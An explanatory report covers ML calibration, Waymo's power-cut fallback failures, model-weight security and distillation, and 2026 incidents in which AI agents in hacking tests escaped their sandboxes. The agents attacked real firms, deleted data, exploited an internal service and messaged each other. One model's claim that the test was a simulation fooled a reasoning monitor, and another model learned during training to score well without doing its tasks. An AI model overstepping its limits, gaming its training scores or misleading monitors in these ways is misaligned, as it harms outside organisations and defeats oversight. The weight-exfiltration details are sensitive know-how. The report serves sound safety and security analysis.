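A system should be right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Developers check this by sorting test cases into bands of confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its share of right answers. If the scores are too high in every band, developers can rescale them using a separate set of cases with known answers.

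Deferral is useful only if a model's confidence scores are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration alone does not guarantee this. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but because its scores are all the same, they can't be used to identify the wrong answers.

Suppose a hospital's model handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong (5%). Staff take over the 100 cases with the lowest confidence, which contain 30 of the errors. The model decides the other 900 and gets 20 wrong (about 2.2%). Deferring 100 cases at random would have removed only about five errors and left the model's error rate at about 5%, so the improvement comes entirely from ranking the cases by confidence. Staff also make mistakes, and if they got ten of the deferred cases wrong, the hospital would end up with 30 errors instead of 50.

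Suppose conditions change and the model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, while its confidence becomes much less useful for identifying them. The 100 least confident cases might then contain only 15 errors. That leaves 85 errors in the other 900 cases, an error rate of 9.4%, compared with 10% without deferral. The staff do as much work as before, but the model's error rate falls by about an eighteenth instead of by more than half. The operator might not notice, because the number of deferred cases stays the same.

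A shift in conditions can also send staff more cases than they can handle. If staff take every case below a fixed level of confidence, and the new conditions rightly lower the model's confidence, staff may receive 400 cases where they used to receive 100, even though the scores are working as intended.

A model can also assign high confidence to inputs that make no sense. A chest X-ray model has to divide its probability among the conditions on its list, even if someone gives it a picture of a hand. Some systems therefore add a separate check that compares the values the model calculates for a new input with those for its training data, and flags inputs that lie far from them. This check can flag the picture of the hand, but it would miss the change in treatment described above, because the admission records would still resemble the training data.

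### What a system does when it cannot be relied on

The EU's AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make high-risk systems robust. The simplest plan is to stop. Stopping is safe for a program that sorts job applications, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. Designers have to find a state that is also safe for the people around the system, such as parked at the kerb.

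A system may be able to keep running under simpler rules. A hospital whose sepsis model fails can go back to a standard checklist, and a driverless car can treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop. Simpler rules are less accurate or slower in normal conditions, but they depend on fewer things.

Redundancy means having a second component that can do the job of the first. If two components each fail on one day in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one day in a million. But if a single event such as a power cut disables both on one day in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often.

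A person can take over if there is enough time, information and staff. The operator can also keep the system out of conditions it handles badly by limiting where it operates, how fast, or in what weather. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 driverless cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer.

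This worked for several hours, but Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 pm requests rose far above their usual level and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among its 829 cars in the area, so many cars must have stopped more than once. Some later accounts wrongly give this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Not all of the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

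Gridlock could occur despite the cars' good record at individual junctions because many requests for help came at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If all 829 cars had asked for help once at the same moment, and the assistants had helped only those cars, each assistant would have had about 12 requests. At an assumed 30 seconds per request, the last car would have waited six minutes. In practice, a car could ask again at the next dark junction, and each waiting car held up the traffic behind it.

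CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo blames the surge in requests. Either would leave a car waiting for an answer, and both may have contributed.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and Waymo's own filing together show that one power cut strained almost every layer of the fallback plan. SFMTA wrote the comments with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, and included records of calls to a hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services.

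| Fallback | What happened to it on 20 December |
|---|---|
| Remote assistants confirm that a car may go | Requests outran the assistants from about 5 pm |
| Cars return to their depots | Waymo's own facilities lost power |
| Emergency services call Waymo's hotline | Dispatchers made 31 calls lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold |
| Firefighters or police move a car themselves | The fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day |

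One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to the hotline. The mayor ended up texting the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He had also had to step in during a much smaller emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

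SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the cars' effect from the power cut's. It found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that many more went unrecorded because staff were busy. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service by refusing new passengers but while cars were still on the streets.

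Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the problem an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Repeated tests of one car at a dark junction could have shown the fallback working, because an assistant would have been free to answer each time. A fallback plan has to work when many units need it at once and when the event that triggered it has also disabled other equipment, so testers need to simulate the whole fleet with the network down and the staff overloaded.

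### What changed afterwards

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also now mark a whole region as having lost power, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without asking, as its director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

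The second change addresses the cause of the backlog by reducing the number of requests rather than adding people to answer them. It also removes a human check in the same conditions the company introduced that check to handle. Whether this is safer depends on how often the assistants would have stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo's public accounts do not include that figure.

Waymo also said that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that its representatives could not say how many people it had added. They also would not commit to connecting the cars' software to the city's notices to avoid an area. California soon made something similar compulsory. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes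 rules that require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars to leave a closed emergency zone within two minutes of receiving the order. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather.

Later incidents had different causes, so a fix for dark traffic lights could not have prevented them. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 News, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several cars stalled in heavy rain, and Waymo halted its Bay Area service for a day.

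By then both the company and the state were relying more on restricting where and when the cars drove. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways that month, after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites. When forecasters predicted more storms and flooding the following week, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service in advance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In May it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove onto flooded roads in Texas.

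An operator can avoid simultaneous requests in a storm by taking its cars off the road beforehand, while everything still works, but earthquakes happen without warning. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies could handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wants companies to have backup remote operations.

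More assistants would do little for a car with no connection. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and he blamed regulators for requiring a connection. If he is right about the cars, parking at the kerb is the better last resort because it does not depend on the network, the assistants or the fire department.

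## Security measures around a deployed model

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and run the models on servers they control, which lets them monitor and restrict customers' queries. Anyone else who obtained the weights could run the model without these controls.

### Why a developer cannot recall stolen weights

A thief who has copied a model's weights can make more copies, and the developer cannot delete them. The classifiers that block dangerous requests, the usage logs and the query limits all run on the developer's servers, so none of them applies to the stolen copy. The thief can also train away the model's refusals. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can correct only its own copy.

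*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why weights are worth stealing. Training a leading model takes data, research and a great deal of computing. It reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model is cheap by comparison. RAND cites an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. It also cites press accounts of models that leaked from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, and counts at least one as an irreversible leak of a leading model.

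### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights. The attacks range from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking into buildings. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop. The table gives the first four. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

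| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own staff | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying hard |
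| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |

SL5 should stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins to turn this level into detailed requirements and describes such attackers as having expertise years ahead of published research.

RAND offers the levels as guidance, not as a test that a company can pass. The experts agreed more about what weak attackers can do than about what states can, partly because many state operations never become public. The measures at the upper levels therefore rest on less evidence.

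Moving from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a developer with many employees. RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks at SL2, because that level does not try to stop them. SL3 reduces this risk by letting insiders use the weights without being able to copy them. Researchers usually need a model's answers or internal values, not the whole file, so the developer can give them software that runs the model but has no command for reading out the weights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website about protecting data centres and weights, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, which would fail even SL2.

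These restrictions slow down research, because staff must ask for permission and can't freely inspect the model. They also protect only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a training method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Someone who learned the method would still need the data and computing power to train a model.

### Encryption and limits on outgoing data

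Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. It protects weights stored on a disk or passing between machines, but a processor needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. An attacker who controls a server while the model is running may therefore be able to read the weights from its memory.

Confidential computing addresses this gap by decrypting data only inside a heavily protected part of the hardware, according to SecurityWeek. Before releasing the key, the developer can require the hardware to prove that it is running approved software. Even a server administrator should then be unable to read the weights. This protection can fail if the chip maker has made a serious mistake or if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights. It also requires suitable hardware, and RAND's list includes it only with the qualifier "when available".

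A limit on outgoing data makes use of the size of the file. The time needed to copy it is

time = size of the file ÷ rate of transfer

A 1-terabyte file contains a trillion bytes, so copying it at 1 megabyte (a million bytes) a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Copying it takes less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second and more than three years at 10 kilobytes a second.

The limit on outgoing data has to cover all routes out of the data centre together, because an attacker using twelve machines at 1 megabyte a second each would finish in about a day. Attackers could also shrink the file first by storing each number at a quarter of its original length. This might make the model slightly worse, but it would cut the time needed to copy the file at 1 megabyte a second from 11.6 days to 2.9.

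The operator's limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let the model's answers through. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabyte a second carries 250,000 tokens a second, and a popular service may need more. An attacker might hide pieces of the weights among those answers, which is one reason to check a sample of them against what the model would have produced.

RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, since an attacker who has taken over a server could switch off a software limit. Even a hardware limit only delays theft. A delay of 11.6 days helps only if someone notices the theft within that period, and some of the intrusions described below went unnoticed for months.

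Both Anthropic and OpenAI reported tightening security around their models in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. As part of the wider security effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features.

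OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption of weights among its controls for more capable models. OpenAI adopted these controls when it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

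### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also learn about a model's weights by querying it. In 2024, researchers showed that they could recover part of some commercial language models this way. The method used a fact about the model's last layer. This layer takes a list of *d* internal values, *h*, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*, to get a score for each of the *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary:

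scores = W · h

Suppose *V* is 100,000 and *d* is 2,000. Each answer comes with 100,000 scores, but only 2,000 numbers determine them. Once an attacker has collected 2,000 sufficiently different lists of scores, every further list is a weighted sum of those. The attacker can learn *d* from the number of lists needed to reach this point, and can also use the lists to recover *W*, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

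This extracts only a small part of the model. In the example, *W* has 200 million weights, while a leading model may have hundreds of billions. An operator can make the method much harder to use by returning text without scores, or only a few rounded scores. Customers who use the scores to judge how confident the model is then lose some or all of that information.

Another way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider who does it may get a model with some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost, though not the original weights.

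Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
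| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Sixteen million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer. That is a small fraction of the trillions used in pre-training, but fine-tuning needs much less text. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

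Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. But its post does not include the underlying records or any reply from the three companies. Anthropic also competes with them, and it argues in the same post that the copying strengthens the case for US limits on chip exports, which it supports. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the accusation in a long debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Using false accounts would break Anthropic's terms either way, but it is less clear how much control a company should have over what others learn from its model's answers.

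### Rate limits, identity checks and restricted access

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can make. RAND includes one at SL3 because copying by either method takes many queries. Attackers can get around the limit by spreading their queries over many accounts. In the alleged campaigns, the 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy customer might reach. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop many ordinary users.

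Closing accounts one at a time does little to stop attempts to copy a model, because resellers replace the closed accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching timing, and thousands of near-identical questions about one narrow skill. It shares what it finds with other AI companies and cloud providers.

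Identity checks make each new account harder to get. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often exploited to set up false accounts, so honest students, researchers and founders also face more checks.

Developers also use identity to decide who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan for tiered access. Most customers get a version that refuses advanced hacking work. A small group of testers can use the full abilities first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

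OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring. It expects these protections to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get a chance to review a flagged action, but a task running through the programming interface stops.

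People defending a system under attack may suffer most from these errors. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, commercial models refused to help its staff analyse the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains that a classifier may be unable to tell someone studying an attack from someone building one. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Attackers can also switch to open models, so restricting access to a closed model helps only while open models are clearly less capable.

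The security of an access tier also depends on the people and companies admitted to it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group early access to Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model. Bloomberg's source said the forum members had not used it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating.

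### Limiting what an agent can reach

The principle of least privilege is to give each agent only the access its task requires. The limits on tools and data that help against prompt injection follow this general rule. Setting permissions takes work for each task, and an agent whose permissions are too narrow may be unable to finish.

Isolation limits the harm if an agent goes beyond its task or runs malicious code. Developers run agents in sandboxes, which are environments cut off from other systems, but stronger separation usually makes agents slower. As The Stack explains, code runs fastest directly on a machine, but it then has direct contact with the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. A container hides other files and programs from the code and limits its use of the processor and memory. Containers on one machine still share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let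 code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and code has to break through another layer to reach the host. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation in August 2026.

Even a well-built sandbox may have an open network connection, because agents often need to download software or query a database. Each permitted connection is a possible way out of the sandbox.

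Requiring a person to approve actions that are hard to undo slows the work. Anthropic and OpenAI also use automated reviewers. Anthropic's tool for programmers, Claude Code, can block dangerous actions without asking the user, and OpenAI has a similar system called auto-review.

Logs let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, but they can help prevent harm only if a person or an automated system reads them in time. RAND recommends protecting logs in hardware at SL4 so that an intruder cannot erase them.

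### The test-environment incidents of 2026

In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in hacking tests had broken into real organisations' systems. The companies had switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, so they relied on isolation to prevent harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and Anthropic later found a fourth. An outside partner, Irregular, built all the tests. Each asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. The incidents had different consequences:

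- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took login credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
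- An unreleased research model compromised another company's application, then stopped when its written reasoning concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it had been unable to abort its task.

Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations it first reached had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised the delay of about three months since April and said that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. The January case took even longer to find, and Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, missed it. A later scan of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

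The isolation around OpenAI's models failed in a different way. The company had cut the agents off from the internet but let them use an internal service for installing software, which was connected to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data, and gained credentials for its internal messaging. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

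In the Anthropic cases, checking the connection before each test would probably have revealed the fault. That check might not have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox. OpenAI's mistake was to rely on one shared service to separate the agents from the internet, so the agents could escape by breaking that service.

The corrections reflect this difference. Anthropic now requires partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to:

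- verify before every test that the sandbox has no internet connection, except to the model itself;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox;
- check that the task has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when it doesn't;
- state in the instructions which systems and actions the test allows;
- monitor the model's actions as they happen, and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

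OpenAI is building new network controls so that breaking into one machine or service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. The company also delayed some training while it strengthened its research systems.

Isolation would not have prevented every incident. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. For such tests, Anthropic now works with the evaluators to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

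### Monitoring and incident response

Monitoring has to be fast to prevent harm. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of records from these tests after they had finished. It now has a classifier that looks for attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the hacking classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents. The reviewer in Claude Code would have stopped two. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that relies on a model's explanation may fail for the same reason that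 the model misbehaves.

OpenAI found that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this result is only weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of attack.

An alert also has to reach someone who understands it and can act. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity made the software service fail. The staff handling the incident did not know what the other team's observation meant, so they repaired the service and let the tests resume. The agents found another way out within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these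 and other signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams respond, and who can stop a run or restart it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts protecting possible victims ahead of continuing the research when responders are unsure, so it will sometimes interrupt harmless work. Half an hour may also be too long when agents act quickly, so OpenAI wants the most serious alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically in future.

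### Red teams, rewards and disclosure

RAND asks for outside security reviews at SL2. At SL3, it calls for an elite outside red team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and permission to act as a dishonest employee. A team with little time or access may find no flaws in a weak system.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, as Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks did. It brings in more people and methods than a single team has, but someone has to check the reports, and attackers may pay more than the bounty for a serious flaw. RAND includes bug bounties at SL2.

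Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix. OpenAI reported one of the flaws behind its July incident to JFrog, which makes the affected software service. It was also reporting two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found during a test. Private reporting works less well for jailbreaks, because a method that works on one company's model may work on others, and no single company can fix every affected model. OpenAI says it is working with other firms on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

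### Why retraining is not like fixing a software bug

Programmers fix an ordinary bug by finding the faulty lines and changing them. They can then rerun the failing case to check that it now works. The change may introduce another bug, but they can usually explain why the old one is gone.

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together, so developers usually can't correct it by finding a faulty line of code. Instead, they train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. This makes the unwanted behaviour less likely in similar situations, but may leave it in others. It can also change behaviour that was fine before. For example, training against prompt injection made one model stop and ask for a code it could have fetched itself.

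In a follow-up, Anthropic simulated a version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution was outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement but only a partial fix. If runs were independent, a model with a 30% rate would have about a 97% chance of taking such an action at least once in ten runs.

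The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the test was a simulation, so the 30% figure may overstate what they would do to a real target. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training data, but it found that adding training tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning seen in the incidents, which may explain part of the improvement.

Developers can sometimes undo a problem if they notice it during training. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to get high scores without doing its tasks properly. The company went back to a version from three days earlier, changed some of the training tasks and resumed training. Undoing a problem is much harder after release, because customers depend on the model and every new version needs testing again. For this reason, OpenAI reruns earlier jailbreaks against its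 current safeguards.

Controls outside the model are easier to repair than the model itself. An operator can close a network connection, withdraw a tool or add a rule to a filter within hours, and then check that the change works. Operators therefore usually start with these measures and use retraining to make failures rarer over time.

### How much outsiders have checked

Multifactor login, encrypted storage, access logs and prompt software updates are common practice in the technology industry. RAND puts them in its first two security levels and ties some to published security baselines. Anthropic and OpenAI also report using isolated test environments, restricted network access, live monitoring of agents and tighter control of model weights, and giving trusted users special access to their most capable hacking models. Their accounts do not show how far Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI do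 the same.

Other measures appear in only one company's account. OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule, while Anthropic describes blocking all outgoing traffic by default across its clusters and publishes its conditions for outside testers. The two companies' August posts on their new controls do not mention confidential computing or hardware limits on outgoing data, and do not give a RAND level. The companies may use such measures without saying so, since details could help an attacker, but customers and governments then cannot compare the companies on these measures.

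Outsiders have checked some of the claims about incidents and safeguards. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and June. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests of its safeguards by US and British government institutes.

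The companies' claims about protecting weights and Anthropic's figures on copying are still self-reported. A truthful description of a safeguard may also leave out where it was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such gap, which Anthropic itself disclosed in August 2026. The company introduced its classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not cover these contractors' chats until April 2026.

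## Why published machine-learning results fail to repeat

Many published machine-learning results do not hold up when another team tests them. This happens even though researchers describe their methods and can share their programs and data, which should make their work easier to check than a company's account of its own security. These failures can occur without fraud. Some scores were too high because information from the test reached the model before it was tested, or because the researchers reported a lucky run. Others may be right, but the researchers left out something a second team needs to repeat them.

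### How leakage inflates a score

Researchers usually divide their data into a training set and a test set, so that the test shows how the model handles cases it has not seen. Leakage happens when a model gets information in training or selection that it would not have in real use. The test score then overstates how well the model will work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight forms of leakage under three headings:

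- The test data are not separate from the training data. Some researchers have no test set at all. Others use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or to choose the model's inputs, or have copies of the same case in both sets.
- The model uses an input it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from those the claim is about. A model that predicts the future may have trained on data from after the test period, or one patient's images may appear in both sets. Researchers may also leave out hard cases, as in a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline patients.

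Earlier researchers had not counted the last heading, unrepresentative test cases, as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because such test cases also produce scores that are too high.

Choosing inputs before splitting the data looks harmless, but it can produce an excellent score from pure noise. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 measurements of each. All the measurements are random numbers, so no model can do better than 50% on new patients. The researcher does the following:

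1. Calculate how strongly each measurement correlates with the illness across all 50 patients, and keep the best 100.
2. Split the patients into 40 for training and 10 for testing.
3. Train a model on the 40, using only the 100 chosen measurements, and test it on the 10.

With 50 patients, the correlation between a random measurement and the illness is typically about 0.14 in either direction. Among 5,000 such measurements, about 100 will have a correlation stronger than 0.33 by chance. The researcher keeps these 100, having used data from all 50 patients to select them, including the ten test patients. The correlations therefore tend to hold among those ten patients too.

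Each measurement is a weak clue, but a model can add up 100 of them. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen ones are shifted towards the right answer by about 0.38 on average. Their total is shifted by about 38, while its random scatter is only about 9. The model therefore classifies nearly all the test patients correctly, and the researcher reports an error rate near zero when the true rate is 50%.

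The remedy is to split the patients first and choose the measurements using only the 40 in the training set. The chosen measurements still seem to predict the illness in those 40, but they have no relation to it in the other ten, so the test gives about 50%, as it should.

Rerunning the authors' code doesn't reveal data leakage, so a result affected by it can still be reproducible in ACM's sense. Kapoor and Narayanan use a stricter definition, under which a finding is reproducible only if the code and data are available and the data analysis is correct.

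### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields. Every review had found leakage, and together they had found errors in 294 papers. The project's Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, updated the totals in May 2024 to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

These totals are a lower limit on the number of affected papers, because reviewers often read only a paper's text, where many mistakes do not show. The totals also do not give a rate for science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had found problems. The share of papers with errors varies a lot between reviews. It was 156 of 171 in a review of law, 22 of 30 in one of computer security, and 39 of 50 and 16 of 62 in two reviews of radiology.

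### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan studied the prediction of civil wars to find out how much leakage affects a field's conclusions. Several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a statistical method political scientists have used for decades. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data, and shared complete code and data.

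Four of the 12 papers contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. If the four errors had been distributed at random, the chance of this match would have been 1 in 495. In one paper, the authors filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others wrongly reused a dataset with values filled in this way, and the fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

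After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC (the ranking measure used for the sepsis models) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it had raised the complex models' scores more because they pick up false patterns more easily. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers.

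Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. One of them used a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The paper reported an AUC of 0.85 for its model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over each of the four models it was compared with was small enough to be due to chance.

### Lucky runs and weak comparisons

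Chance affects results even when there is no leakage. The random choices in training usually depend on a number called the seed, and runs with different seeds score slightly differently. If researchers run their own method many times, report the best score and compare it with a single run of an older method, they will usually seem to have made progress.

Suppose a new method and an old one both average 90% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The table shows what happens if the researchers run the old method once and report the best of several runs of the new one, assuming scores follow a normal distribution.

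| Runs of the new method | Average lead of its best run | Chance that it appears better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 3 | 0.42 points | 75% |
| 5 | 0.58 points | 83% |
| 10 | 0.77 points | 91% |
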